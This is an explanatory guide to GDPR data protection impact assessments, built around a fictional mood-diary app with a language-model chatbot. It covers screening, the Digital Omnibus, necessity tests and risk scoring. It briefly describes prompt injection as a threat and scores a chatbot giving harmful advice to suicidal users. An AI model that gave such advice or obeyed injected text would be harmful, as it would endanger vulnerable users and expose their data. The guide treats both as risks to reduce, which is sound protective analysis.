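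The code editor meets one criterion, large scale, which is not enough here because the data reveal so little about the users. That conclusion depends on what the reports contain. Many programs can also send a memory dump, a copy of what the program held in memory when it failed. A dump from a code editor could include passwords, or patient records that a hospital's programmer had open. If the firm collected dumps from 300,000 users, it would probably need a DPIA. The firm would also have to screen again before adding an AI assistant that sends users' code to an outside model.

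### Recording a "no"

The GDPR does not prescribe a form for the result of screening. However, because of the accountability rule, a controller that skips a DPIA should be able to show why. The EDPB template is of little help here, because its tick-boxes cover only reasons for doing an assessment. The code editor's maker could write something like this:

> **Screening record: crash reports**
>
> The head of engineering completed this screening on 2 November 2026, before the release of version 8. After a crash, the editor sends its version number, the operating system, the location of the error in the editor's code and a random installation number. The firm uses the reports only to fix faults and deletes them after 90 days. None of the situations in Article 35(3) applies, because the reports contain no special categories of data and the firm neither makes decisions about users nor monitors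 a public area. The processing is not on the regulator's list either. It meets one of the nine criteria, large scale, because the editor has 300,000 users. The firm still expects no high risk, because the reports describe faults in the program and are sent only after a crash. Engineers read 200 test reports and found no file names or text from users' files. The DPO agreed on 4 November 2026, and the firm will not carry out a DPIA. It will screen again before it collects memory dumps, introduces user accounts or adds an AI assistant.

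The record is short, but a regulator could check most of it. It describes the actual data, states that one criterion applies and explains why that does not change the conclusion. The 200 test reports matter because developers can be wrong about what their own software sends. A note that only called the crash reports "low risk" would give the regulator nothing to check and the firm no reminder to look again when the product changes.

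### The Digital Omnibus

The EU is considering replacing the national lists with common ones. The change is part of the Digital Omnibus, a package that the European Commission proposed on 19 November 2025 to simplify the GDPR and other digital laws. The Commission estimated that the package would save businesses up to 5 billion euros in administrative costs by 2029 (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*).

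Under the Commission's proposal, the EDPB would have nine months from the date the new regulation applied to draft a list of processing that requires a DPIA, a list of processing that does not, and a common template and method. The Commission would then review the drafts and change them if necessary, and it could adopt them through an implementing act, a binding measure that sets out how to apply a law. The lists, template and method would be reviewed at least every three years. National lists would remain valid until the Commission adopted the implementing act.

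The proposal keeps the general test and the three situations in Article 35(3), so the mood-diary company would still need a DPIA. The code editor's maker might benefit more, because the proposal would make an EU-wide list of exempt processing compulsory, whereas regulators can currently choose whether to publish their own lists. If the EU-wide list included simple crash reports, the firm could cite it instead of defending its own judgement.

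The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises the EU's own institutions, adopted a joint opinion on the package on 11 February 2026. They supported common rules on which processing requires a DPIA and agreed that the EDPB should draft the lists and the template, according to Hayes Solicitors' *EDPB and EDPS Back Digital Omnibus Simplification*.

The disagreement is mainly about who should adopt the lists. European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of civil-rights groups, also wants more consistent practice. But its *Analysis of the proposed changes to the GDPR, article by article* opposes giving the Commission this power, because EDRi fears that it would politicise technical judgements about risk. EDRi would leave the lists to the national regulators, coordinated through the EDPB. EDRi's concern is reasonable, because regulators must be independent, while the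 Commission also has a policy of reducing costs for business. However, national regulators have had since 2018 to align their lists, and a company operating in several countries still has to compare them.

The member states moved towards EDRi's view in a draft negotiating position of 22 June 2026, the Council of the EU's *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026). Under it, the EDPB would itself establish and publish the lists, template and method. The Commission could still adopt the template through an implementing act, but only in the form the EDPB had established. National lists would stay valid until the EDPB published the common ones.

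The draft would also give screening more consequences. Controllers would have to take particular account of the EU-wide lists when designing data protection into their products. In some simple customer relationships, a controller could omit information that it must now give people if its processing was unlikely to cause a high risk. If a controller wrongly decided that its processing was not high-risk, people could then lose both an assessment and an explanation of how it uses their data.

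Governments did not approve the June draft. Germany and seven other member states asked for more time, according to *Digital Omnibus*, by the Czech technology association AAVIT. Member states' ambassadors agreed a mandate on 21 October 2026 (document ST 14756/26), which the Council of the EU announced the same day in *Digital rulebook* (2026). The last changes included stronger protection for trade secrets and a Commission report on whether the obligations are proportionate for small companies, according to Rijo's *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks* (2026). The June draft is still useful evidence of what governments wanted for Article 35, but the October mandate may differ from it.

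The European Parliament had no position at that point and no date for a vote. Rijo reported that its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments, and that the privacy group noyb judged that 248 from the centre-right EPP group would weaken privacy. Parliament must settle its position before it can negotiate a final text with the Council and the Commission (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). EU leaders had called for agreement by the end of 2026, which now looks unlikely. On 23 November, Duball quoted the responsible commissioner, Michael McGrath, who was still defending the plans, as saying that simplification "does not mean deregulation" (*McGrath unpacks European Commission's stance on digital rulebook updates*, 2026).

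Even after an agreement, the EDPB would have nine months to prepare the common lists, counted from the date the new rules applied. A company screening a product now should therefore use its national regulator's list.

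## Describing the system and testing whether the processing is necessary

When a controller has to do a DPIA, Article 35(7) requires it to describe the processing (point (a)) and assess whether the processing is necessary and proportionate to its purposes (point (b)). The description comes first. In the EDPB template, it is in parts 1 and 2, and the two tests are in part 3. The tests depend heavily on the description, because a company cannot justify sending data to someone if it does not know it is doing so.

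### Drawing the data flow

In part 1, the controller lists the personal data and the purposes, then divides the processing into stages from collection to deletion. The EDPB notes on the form that data flow diagrams should ideally supplement the table of stages. It makes sense to draw the diagram first, because a list written from memory tends to contain only what users type and what the company stores. Someone who draws a chat message's path has to decide where every arrow goes, and is more likely to find the copies, logs and recipients.

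Outside code is easy to leave out of the diagram. The analytics kit runs inside the app on the user's phone and sends its data straight to the analytics firm, bypassing the company's servers, so a developer who draws the diagram from the database and the server code will miss it. The kit may also contain other firms' code that nobody at the company chose.

The model vendor appears in the server code, but perhaps only as a line that sends text and receives a reply. Developers may therefore draw the model as part of their own system, although it belongs to another company with its own servers, logs and subcontractors.

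The EDPB's *Template [2026] for Data Protection Impact Assessment (‘DPIA’) Explainer* (2026) tells controllers to describe the full chain of processors and sub-processors and to list the supporting assets, the things the processing relies on, such as servers, phones, staff, contracts and AI models. Controllers may group assets and leave out small, generic or easily replaced ones. The explainer specifically mentions interfaces that share data with third parties as assets to include, so an analytics kit belongs on the list even though it takes only a few minutes to install and a competitor's kit would do the same job.

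The company can check the diagram against the list of outside libraries in the app's code. It can also record the network traffic of a test phone, much as Privacy Company did with Copilot, and some tools extract data flows from code automatically. The mood-diary company's table of stages might look like this:

| Stage | What happens | Who handles the data |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | A user rates their mood, writes an entry or sends the chatbot a message. | The company |
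| Use | The server sends the message to the model, with the past week's diary entries as context, and receives a reply. | The company, the model vendor and its subcontractors |
| Storage | The server saves entries and chats and makes backups, which last 30 days. The vendor keeps each message in its logs for 30 days. | The company, its hosting firm and the vendor |
| Sharing | The analytics kit sends the names of the screens a user opens, the times and a device number. | The analytics firm |
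| Deletion | The server deletes chats after 24 months, and entries when the user deletes them or closes the account. | The company and its hosting firm |

### Justifying each item of data

In part 2, the controller chooses a legal basis for each purpose from the six in Article 6 of the GDPR, which include consent, a contract with the data subject and the controller's legitimate interests. It also records which Article 9 exception it relies on for special categories of data, and who receives each item. The main entries for the app, condensed from several of the template's tables, could be:

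| Data | Purpose | Legal basis | Recipients | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Email address and password | Logging in | Contract | Hosting firm | Until the user closes the account |
| Mood scores and diary entries | Showing users their own record, giving the chatbot context | Contract, and explicit consent for health data | Hosting firm, model vendor | Until the user deletes them |
| Chats | Replying, letting users reread chats, handling complaints | Contract, and explicit consent for health data | Hosting firm, model vendor | 24 months |
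| Usage data | Finding screens that confuse users | Explicit consent | Analytics firm | Unknown |

The company needs explicit consent for usage data too, because the name of a screen, such as "panic attacks", can reveal something about a user's health. The "unknown" in the last row shows that the company has been sending data to a firm without knowing how long the firm keeps it. The company must find out before it can finish the DPIA.

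Users also write about partners and colleagues, who have not consented. This is a legal difficulty for any diary or chat service, particularly when an entry mentions someone else's illness. The company should describe the problem in the DPIA and limit what it does with such data, for instance by never building profiles of the people users mention.

The controller also lists its measures for complying with each data-protection principle and data-subject right, and gives the status of each. Under the EDPB's definitions, a "planned" measure exists only as an intention or design. A "partially implemented" measure lacks important elements; for example, a deletion program might clear the database but miss a second copy. An "implemented" measure works in the live service, and the controller has evidence of this. A DPIA for a product that has not launched should therefore contain few measures marked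 "implemented".

### What an AI system adds

The EDPB's draft template has no separate section on AI, although the EDPB (2026) noted in its minutes that it had collected feedback from the Commission's AI Office. Anyone using the draft has to fit information about an AI system and the lawfulness of its training into the general fields. In its response to the consultation, the Confederation of European Data Protection Organisations (CEDPO, 2026), which represents associations of data protection officers, asked for a short prompt about AI covering matters such as accuracy, bias and human oversight. The Catalan *DPIA-FRIA Model Template* already has several pages for describing an AI system and a heading on the lawfulness of training.

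The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) is a good guide to what to include when describing an AI model. The Board wrote it for regulators and did not analyse DPIAs in it, but much of what the Board tells them to check also belongs in a developer's description.

**Training data.** A developer should record where its training data came from, how it selected and filtered them, and which sources it excluded. Ideally, the documentation should give regulators the sources' web addresses. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a consultation draft from July, offer newer advice on web scraping, the automated collection of data from websites. Before collecting anything, a developer should consider synthetic data, set precise criteria and exclude sites that clearly object. The Board recommends keeping the data accurate by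 using reliable sources, recording the date of collection and validating the data before training. The draft does not cover training on an organisation's own data, so it would not apply if the diary company wanted to train a model on its users' chats.

The company cannot supply these details about its vendor's model, but it should at least check whether the training data came from a leak and whether a regulator or court has found the training unlawful. How thorough the check must be depends partly on the risk to the people in the training data. Regulators may take into account a vendor's declaration under the AI Act that its system complies with data-protection law, but the EDPB does not treat it as conclusive.

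**Memorised data.** Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. According to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), personal data can remain "absorbed" in these numbers. Researchers have extracted training data from some models. The EDPB therefore accepts that a model is anonymous only if both the likelihood of extracting personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood of obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are insignificant. A model open to the public may have to withstand more kinds of attack than one that only employees can use. Passing the developer's tests is evidence only that the model resists the attacks the developer tried.

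If the vendor claims its model is anonymous, the diary company should ask for the test results. If the model is not anonymous, using it may affect people who have never opened the app but whose data the vendor used to train it. The company would have to consider these people separately from its users.

In the app, the prompt (the text the model receives) contains a week of diary entries as well as the user's latest message. The description must cover both, along with the copies in the vendor's logs. The EDPB also distinguishes between using what people type to adapt the service to them and using it to improve the model for everyone. Users may well expect the chatbot to use last week's entries when it replies to them, but they are less likely to expect those entries to influence its answers to strangers. Mentioning this use in the privacy policy does not necessarily change what they expect.

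**Accuracy.** A language model can produce false statements about real people. The template has a field for "quality metrics, requirements or thresholds", but CEDPO found its meaning unclear and asked for examples. The diary company could use the field to record how often, in test chats with invented users, the bot refers to a diagnosis or event that the user never mentioned. It could also set a rate above which it will not release a new version.

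Companies that train models often rely on legitimate interests as their legal basis for processing personal data. The EDPB accepts that developing a chatbot to assist users may be a legitimate interest, but the developer must also need the data for that purpose, and people's own interests and rights must not override the developer's. Measures that the law already requires do not count as extra safeguards when the developer weighs its interest against theirs.

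Legitimate interests are not among the Article 9 exceptions, so the diary company cannot rely on them alone for health data. It would also struggle to treat some chats as ordinary data, because the Court of Justice has held that the stricter rules apply to the whole set if an organisation collects sensitive and other data together and cannot separate them at the time of collection. Drawing on a 2019 judgment about search engines, the EDPB considers that the rules may apply less strictly to sensitive data that developers collect incidentally when scraping websites, provided they have taken measures to avoid collecting and spreading such data. The diary company is unlikely to benefit from this, because its app invites people to write about their moods and so the health data it collects are hardly incidental.

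### The necessity test

Processing is necessary if it achieves its purpose and no less intrusive method would do so as effectively. The EDPB expects evidence for both, including a comparison with the alternatives the controller considered. For example, a company cannot justify storing old chats for users to reread if users never reread them, however little harm the storage does.

It is less clear how good an alternative must be before the controller has to choose it. In its opinion on AI models, the EDPB refers to alternatives that are reasonably available and achieve the purpose "just as effectively". But in a footnote it quotes a stricter view from *Huber* (2008), a case about Germany's central register of foreign nationals. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court of Justice, argued that local registers were preferable if they worked adequately, even if the central one was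 more effective or convenient.

The Court accepted a central register if it contained only the necessary data and centralisation allowed the residence rules to be applied more effectively. A controller can therefore probably reject an alternative that works noticeably worse, but it should be able to show the difference.

The EDPB considers processing personal data unnecessary if an AI model that involves no personal data would serve the purpose. For instance, a developer that wants to teach a chatbot to recognise requests for a password reset should first try invented messages.

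### The proportionality test

Processing that passes the necessity test may still do more harm than its benefits justify. In the proportionality test, the controller compares the benefits for data subjects, itself and society with the effects on people's rights. The EDPS (2020) suggests looking at how many people the processing affects, what data it involves, how long it lasts and whether it allows precise conclusions about people's private lives. The mood-diary app does badly on all of these because it involves two years of intimate chats from 40,000 people. If a measure is disproportionate, the controller should add safeguards, such as collecting less data or setting an expiry date.

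CEDPO thinks some users will find it counterintuitive that the template puts the effects on people before the two tests. The order is defensible because the controller needs to know the effects before weighing them. However, the template gives little help with the weighing.

One of the documents it cites, the EDPS's *Necessity Toolkit* (2017), is a checklist for new legislation. The diary company weighs people's rights against its own product rather than a public interest, as a parliament would, so it has an obvious reason to favour itself. The Brussels research group d.pia.lab (2026) has asked the EDPB for more practical criteria for identifying less intrusive alternatives and a clearer account of how proportionality relates to risk assessment.

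### How the tests differ from a security review

An engineer reviewing the security of the chat database would check how it is encrypted, who can open it and whether the backups work. They could reasonably conclude that the company protects two years of chats well, but the company would still not know whether it should have them.

This is why the EDPB lists by-design risks, which exist even when everything works as intended, separately from deviation risks, such as faults and attacks. Suppose a court in a custody dispute orders the company to hand over a parent's chats. This is a by-design risk, because the parent may suffer serious harm from the company having kept the chats, even though nobody broke into anything. CEDPO warns that business teams may see the two lists as repetition and wants the EDPB to explain the difference better.

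The two kinds of work overlap. According to the EDPB, technical safeguards that make people harder to identify can help a controller meet the necessity test. If the diary company removed user numbers from the messages it sends to the vendor, it would reduce both the intrusion and the damage from a leak at the vendor. But encrypting the stored chats would not justify keeping them for two years.

### Redesigning the 24-month retention

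To test the retention period, the diary company has to consider each purpose separately. The chatbot itself uses only the current conversation and the past week's diary entries. That leaves users who want to reread their chats and support staff who investigate complaints about replies. Suppose the company checks its records and finds that nobody had chosen 24 months for a particular reason. A developer had simply copied the figure from another product. The entry in part 3 could read:

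> **Necessity of keeping chats for 24 months**
>
> The company keeps chats so that users can reread them and support staff can investigate complaints. In the past year, 97% of the chats that users reopened were less than 60 days old, and support staff needed none older than 75 days. Keeping chats for 90 days would therefore meet almost every need. Users who want a chat for longer can save it on their own phone, where the company cannot read it. The company also considered keeping chats for 24 months without user numbers, but rejected this because people often mention names and workplaces in the text. Keeping all chats for 24 months is therefore not necessary, and the server will delete them after 90 days.

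The processing passes the first half of the test because storing chats for two years lets people reread them. It fails the second half because the shorter period, combined with saving chats on the phone, lets people reread them just as well with less intrusion. With the shorter period, the company will hold about an eighth as many chats at any one time if people keep using the chatbot at the same rate.

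Possible future use in training a model is not a good reason to keep old chats. Even where a controller can rely on legitimate interests, the EDPB requires the interest to be real and present, not speculative.

The company then has to correct the retention period, the deletion stage and the privacy notice in the rest of the DPIA, and add the new option to save chats. Because backups last another 30 days, the last copy on the company's own systems disappears after up to 120 days, and the description should also give that figure. Before deleting existing chats that are past the new limit, the company should give users time to save them. The new deletion rule stays "planned" until the program is running and somebody has checked that old chats are gone.

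The shorter period also makes the chatbot easier to justify under the proportionality test, though 40,000 people's health data remain sensitive. The change does not stop the chatbot from giving a vulnerable user harmful advice, and the company has to consider that danger when it scores the risks.

The analytics kit may fail the necessity test as well. The diary company wants to know which screens confuse its users, and could perhaps find out by counting visits on its own server without using a device number. It needs to try this before it approves the DPIA. The analytics firm also uses the data to improve its own products, which does not serve the diary company's purpose.

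### The objection that the template is too long

The blank template is about 18 pages long, and a completed one will be considerably longer. CEDPO supports a common form but warns that some fields can become very burdensome without necessarily improving the analysis. For example, it thinks a controller could often just state a processor's role and tasks and confirm that a contract exists, without repeating all its terms. CEDPO proposes separating the core information most DPIAs need from additional prompts for complex or riskier processing.

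The digital-advertising trade body IAB Europe goes further in its *Response to the public consultation on the EDPB DPIA Template* (2026), calling the template "too complex and sophisticated for many organisations", especially small and medium-sized ones. It argues that the template exceeds the requirements of Article 35, and that controllers may repeat the same analysis without protecting anyone better.

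IAB Europe's objection about the burden on "moderate-risk processing activities" is weak, because the law requires a DPIA only where a high risk is likely, and IAB Europe accepts that many of the extra elements are useful for particularly high-risk processing. A company's size is also a poor measure of how much detail its DPIA needs. The diary company may have only a few employees, but its users' chats are as sensitive as they would be at a large company.

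The EDPB argues that set fields prompt complete answers, reduce errors and save time. According to its guide, the same fact deliberately appears in more than one section because it can serve a different function in each. The retention period, for instance, helps describe the data's path, needs its own justification and can be a source of risk. Repetition can also expose mistakes, such as a 90-day retention limit in one table and a deletion program set to 24 months in another. To keep the work manageable, controllers may write concisely, refer to existing analyses and keep detailed inventories in separate documents.

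CEDPO's division into core and additional fields seems better than giving small companies a shorter form. The diary company could safely be brief about codes of conduct and the details of its hosting contract, but it needed the fields for recipients and retention. While filling those in, it discovered that it did not know how long the analytics firm kept its data and that it had no good reason to keep chats for 24 months.

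## Scoring the risks and choosing safeguards

Points (c) and (d) of Article 35(7) cover the risks to data subjects' rights and freedoms and the measures the controller plans to take against those risks. Under Recital 76, the controller should judge the likelihood and severity of each risk objectively.

### Risks to people

A DPIA covers harm to data subjects, which can be very different from the risks most companies already assess for themselves, such as fines, lost customers and downtime. If a support employee at the diary company shows a user's chats to the user's husband, her marriage may end, while the company may lose only one subscription. A week-long payment failure would lose the company a lot of money but hardly affect its users.

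Under point (d), the controller must also take account of the rights and legitimate interests of "other persons concerned". For the diary company, these include the partners and colleagues users write about.

### By-design and deviation risks

The EDPB template separates by-design risks, which exist even if everyone follows the rules, from deviation risks, such as bugs, mistakes and attacks. The controller scores both kinds in one table.

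For each risk, the controller records a threat, its source and its impact on people. The EDPB defines a threat as a circumstance or event that could harm people's rights and freedoms, and a risk source as its underlying cause. In the diary app, the risk source is the permanent device number that the analytics kit sends. The threat is that the analytics firm links visits to the "panic attacks" screen with the same phone's activity in other apps. The impact might be that a colleague sees advertisements for anxiety medication on the user's phone. This is a by-design risk because it can arise without anyone making a mistake.

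The sources of deviation risks are more familiar to engineers. The EDPB's examples include software bugs, wrong access rights, data sent to the wrong recipient, accounts that nobody closed when an employee left, phishing and ransomware. The controller must consider at least three kinds of event:

- Someone gains illegitimate access to data. An intruder might copy the stored chats.
- Data change when they should not. A bug might put one user's mood scores in another user's diary.
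- Data disappear. A faulty update might erase a diary that a user wanted to show to a psychiatrist.

Some risks could go in either list. The diary company treats harmful advice from the chatbot as a by-design risk because language models produce some bad replies in normal operation, though it could also be listed as a malfunction. The choice of list matters less than listing the risk once and scoring it.

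### Likelihood times severity

Controllers usually calculate the level of a risk by multiplying its likelihood by its severity. The EDPB lets them choose the scale and notes that most methods have between two and five levels. With four levels for each factor, there are 16 combinations but only nine possible results: 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 16. The controller must explain in the DPIA what each level means, how it ranks the risks and which results it accepts. It should decide this before scoring any risks, or it will be tempted to set the limit for acceptable risk just above its own results.

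The controller scores each risk twice. Inherent risk is the level with the initially planned safeguards in place, so if the diary company always intended to encrypt its database, the first score reflects encryption. Residual risk is the level that remains after additional safeguards. The company's plan already includes the 90-day limit on chats, so the company may not count that limit as an additional safeguard.

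The controller may adjust a score for what the EDPB calls modulating factors. A very large number of data subjects, sensitive data, vulnerable people or high exposure to attackers can raise it, and good design choices can lower it. The EDPB does not specify by how much. The controller also risks counting the same fact twice. If the diary company rates the severity of a leak as 4 because the chats are about mental health, it has already taken their sensitivity into account.

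### The CNIL's four levels

The French regulator's method gives the most concrete help with scoring. The CNIL's *PIA, knowledge bases* (2018) describe four levels of severity, with examples of physical, material and moral harm:

| Level | What people experience | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Negligible | A few inconveniences that they overcome without any problem | Spam, advertising for ordinary products |
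| 2. Limited | Significant inconveniences that they can overcome with some difficulty | A missed promotion, advertising that reveals a pregnancy |
| 3. Significant | Serious consequences that they should be able to overcome, with real difficulty | Losing a job, divorce, blackmail, depression |
| 4. Maximum | Consequences that they may never overcome | Death, lasting psychological illness, loss of family ties |

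The likelihood score depends on how vulnerable a system is and how capable the people or events threatening it are. In the CNIL's example, the theft of paper files scores 4 if the files are in a public lobby, 3 if they are in offices behind a reception desk, 2 if they are in a room with a badge reader, and 1 if the room also has an access code.

Applying the CNIL's examples takes some judgement. The CNIL lists disability as an example of "minor but real harm" at level 2, which is hard to defend for most disabilities, and it warns that severity can differ greatly with the context. The controller can also adjust the levels, raising severity if the data identify people easily or have many recipients, and raising likelihood if the system is open to the internet.

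In the CNIL's *PIA, templates* (2018), the controller scores the severity and likelihood of only three risks: illegitimate access to data, unwanted change to data and disappearance of data. It places each risk on a map with severity on one axis and likelihood on the other, rather than multiplying the two scores. It judges purposes, consent, retention and other legal requirements separately, as "acceptable" or as something it can improve. The CNIL's *PIA, methodology* (2015) explains that this is because the fundamental principles are "non-negotiable", whatever the severity and likelihood of the risks.

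This prevents a controller from using a low score to excuse a missing legal basis. However, it leaves no obvious place to score a lawful by-design risk, such as a court ordering the diary company to hand over a parent's chats, so a company that has used the CNIL's forms must add and score its by-design risks before completing the EDPB template.

### The German Standard Data Protection Model

The German regulators jointly publish the Standard Data Protection Model, which is Germany's entry in the EDPB's list of national methods. It translates the GDPR's requirements into seven protection goals. Three of them, confidentiality, integrity and availability, come from information security and roughly match the CNIL's three events. The others are:

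- data minimisation
- unlinkability, which means that nobody can combine the data or use them for another purpose
- transparency
- intervenability, which means that people can exercise their rights and the controller can correct or stop the processing

The controller applies each goal to its data, technical systems and procedures. It decides whether people need a normal or a high level of protection, then chooses measures from a catalogue. It sets this level before counting any safeguards, whereas inherent risk in the EDPB template already includes the planned ones. A controller that switches between the two methods should therefore not copy its ratings across.

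The model is better than the CNIL's at identifying by-design risks because it treats the controller as a possible source of risk. Under unlinkability, the diary company would have to ask what stops its own marketing department from using mood scores to choose when to offer a subscription. The model also reveals conflicts between goals. For instance, keeping backups longer improves availability but weakens data minimisation.

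With only two levels of protection, the model cannot rank risks finely. Almost everything in a mood diary would need high protection.

### LINDDUN

Researchers at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, developed LINDDUN to help engineers find privacy threats in a software design. The analyst draws a data flow diagram and goes through it element by element, checking for seven categories of threat, whose initials form the name:

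- Linking means connecting pieces of data about the same person or group, as the analytics firm could do with a device number.
- Identifying means working out who someone is. An employee might recognise a user from a workplace mentioned in a chat.
- Non-repudiation means that people cannot plausibly deny something they did or wrote. A dated chat could prove in court that a parent had been drinking.
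- Detecting means learning that someone is involved without reading their data. An employer that runs the office network could see that a phone contacts the diary's server every lunchtime.
- Data disclosure means collecting, storing, using or sharing more personal data than necessary, such as sending the model a week of diary entries if one day would do.
- Unawareness and unintervenability mean that people do not know enough about what happens to their data or cannot influence it.
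- Non-compliance means departing from the law, standards or good practice, for example by keeping chats past their deletion date.

Privacy can differ from security. For example, a bank wants proof that a customer ordered a transfer (non-repudiation), but a diary user may be safer if nobody can prove what they wrote.

LINDDUN is good at finding threats, and researchers have used it to analyse real mental-health apps. It has no scoring method, so the analyst has to rank the threats another way. The diary company could sensibly use LINDDUN to find its risks, the CNIL's scales to score them and the German catalogue to look for measures.

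### Risks specific to language models

*AI Privacy Risks & Mitigations* (Barberá, 2025) follows a user's message through a language-model service and lists what can go wrong at each stage. The EDPB commissioned the report but does not necessarily share its views. Barberá intends the report to complement a DPIA, not replace it. Four of the risks are particularly relevant to the mood diary.

**Memorisation.** Besides extracting memorised data, an attacker may be able to tell whether a particular person's data were in the training set (membership inference). For a model trained on therapy chats, this alone would reveal that the person had used the service. Barberá recommends testing regularly for repeated training data, using smaller models, and applying differential privacy, which adds random noise so that no single record has much influence. The diary company does not train a model, and its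 contract does not allow the vendor to train on its chats. If the company did train one, memorisation would become one of its main risks.

**Inference of health traits.** A model can guess things a person never disclosed. Barberá gives the example of a travel-booking assistant that could infer a health condition from someone's trips. Staab and colleagues at ETH Zurich found in 2023 that language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from people's Reddit posts, and the best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. Current models are much more capable, so they probably do at least as well. In the diary, a user might write about sleeping badly and avoiding friends, and the chatbot might reply as if they had depression. The company would then hold a diagnosis the user never gave it if the guess is right, and the user may believe the guess even if it is wrong.

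**Leakage through prompts.** Users type sensitive details into a chatbot, often without knowing who will store them. In the diary app, past entries go to the vendor with each message. Attackers can also use prompt injection, text that tricks a model into ignoring its instructions. According to Barberá, no defence against this is foolproof. The company can limit the damage by having its server give the model only the logged-in user's entries. A successful attacker then sees only their own diary, whereas a model able to search the whole database might expose other people's.

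**False statements about people.** In March 2025 the privacy group noyb complained to the Norwegian regulator after ChatGPT told a man that he had murdered two of his children. The reply mixed the false claim with correct details, including his home town. The diary's chatbot could falsely claim that a user had once described a partner as violent. Barberá warns that people may rely too heavily on such output, particularly about health or money. The report recommends disclaimers, among other measures, but someone in distress at night is unlikely to give them much weight.

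Barberá also compiles a general list of 11 risks. Several, such as unlawful transfers of data and failing to grant people their rights, are breaches of the GDPR. The list is useful for checking that no risk has been missed, but under the CNIL's principle, a low risk score does not allow a company to accept an unlawful transfer.

### Choosing safeguards

Barberá describes four ways to treat a risk: reduce it, avoid it by removing its cause, transfer it to another party, or accept it. Transfer comes from general risk management and is of little use in a DPIA. Insurance would pay the diary company after a leak, but the chats would still be public. Outsourcing doesn't help much either, because the company remains the controller.

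Avoiding a risk is usually the most reliable choice. After the company removes the analytics kit, it no longer has to check the kit's settings after every update. If the company doesn't avoid a risk, it can try to lower the likelihood, the severity or both. Stricter access rights make a leak less likely, while storing chats separately from names and email addresses limits the harm if one happens.

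In the EDPB template, the controller lists technical, contractual and organisational measures, states which risks each one addresses, and discusses whether the measure is appropriate and effective. A residual risk score that depends on a planned measure is a forecast, so the template also has a field for the team responsible for the measure and the timetable for implementing it.

Safeguards can create risks of their own. To protect users in crisis, the diary company could scan every message for signs of suicidal thoughts, but this would be a new use of health data that the company would have to describe, justify and score. Barberá's recommendations on logging contain a similar tension: organisations that use language models should log and monitor queries for signs of attack, but providers should log as little as possible. The diary company might compromise by recording the time and length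 of suspicious messages but not their text.

### Scoring the mood-diary app

The company uses the CNIL's scales and multiplies the results, with likelihood first. Before scoring, it decides to accept results up to 6. It also requires a separate written justification for any risk with a severity of 4, however low the result. Six of its risks are:

| Risk | Type | Before | Additional safeguard | After |
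|---|---|---|---|---|
| A user in crisis receives harmful advice | By-design | 3×4=12 | Crisis detection that stops the chatbot and shows a helpline | 2×4=8 |
| The chatbot presents a guessed diagnosis as fact | By-design | 3×3=9 | A filter for conditions that the user has not mentioned | 2×3=6 |
| Therapy chats reach the analytics firm | Deviation | 3×4=12 | Removing the kit and counting screen visits on the company's own server | 1×4=4 |
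| An intruder copies stored chats | Deviation | 2×4=8 | Storing chats separately from account details, with different keys | 2×3=6 |
| A bug mixes up two users' entries | Deviation | 2×3=6 | A check of the user number on every entry, with automatic tests | 1×3=3 |
| A faulty update erases diary entries | Deviation | 2×2=4 | A monthly test that the backups work | 1×2=2 |

The analytics kit normally sends only the names of screens, but the company found that it can also record the text on them. A single setting prevents this, and a mistake or an automatic update could change it, so the company rates the likelihood as 3. The severity is 4 because the company could not get the chats back from the firm or from anyone the firm had shared them with. Removing the kit lowers the likelihood to 1 but leaves the severity at 4, because the chats would be just as sensitive if they did reach the firm.

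The intruder scenario resembles a real case from 2020, when an extortionist emailed patients of Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and threatened to publish their therapy notes. The CNIL places blackmail at level 3, but publishing the notes could cause lasting psychological harm, so the company initially scores the severity at 4.

The entry for harmful advice could read:

> **Harmful advice to a user in crisis**
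>
> The chatbot may discourage a suicidal user from seeking help or suggest that they stop taking medication. Two psychologists wrote 400 test conversations with invented users, and the chatbot gave harmful advice in 22, so the company rates the likelihood as 3. The severity is 4 because a user could die. The company will add a program that detects signs of a crisis, stops the chatbot and shows a helpline number. A test version of the program let harmful advice through in 3 of 400 new conversations. The company lowers the likelihood only to 2, because real users will write things that the psychologists did not think of. The program will also process health data in a new way, which the company has added to the description in part 1. The residual score is 8, so the company does not accept the risk and cannot release the chatbot in this form.

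The test conversations make the entry much more useful than the numbers alone, because a regulator could ask to see them and might reasonably object that two psychologists are too few. It would struggle to assess a score of 3 given without explanation.

### Problems with the arithmetic

In the table, therapy chats reaching the analytics firm have a final score of 4, the same as the initial score for losing diary entries. Yet losing diary entries is an occasional inconvenience, while the exposure of therapy chats could ruin someone's life. The levels only rank harms, so multiplying them does not measure anything. Death, at severity 4, is certainly more than twice as bad as a missed promotion, at severity 2.

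The EDPB addresses this in a footnote. It says that a controller may have to treat a risk as unacceptable if the severity is very high, even when the likelihood is low. Barberá builds the same idea into a matrix that replaces the multiplication. Three combinations that would all give 4 come out differently:

| Likelihood | Severity | Product | Level in Barberá's matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | Very high |
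| 2 | 2 | 4 | Medium |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | Medium |

The matrix handles rare disasters better, but it overstates risks that the company has removed. Its scale has no zero, so level 1 covers both very unlikely events and events that can no longer happen. The analytics firm's risk would therefore still be "very high" after the company deleted the kit. In such a case, the company should record that the data flow no longer exists.

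Likelihood can also mean either the chance of harm to one person or the chance of harm across all users over a given period, so a controller needs to state which it is scoring. In the second test, the chatbot gave harmful advice in three of 400 conversations, or 0.75%. At that rate, the company should expect seven or eight harmful replies in a year with 1,000 such conversations, and at least one is almost certain. For severe harm, the chance across all users is more informative.

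More elaborate scoring does not necessarily solve these problems. Barberá's own framework has seven criteria for likelihood, such as how often people use the system and how robust it is, and 11 for severity. The controller averages the scores for each, but seven of the severity criteria are "stoppers", and the highest score among them overrides the severity average. This prevents several mild scores from offsetting a catastrophic one.

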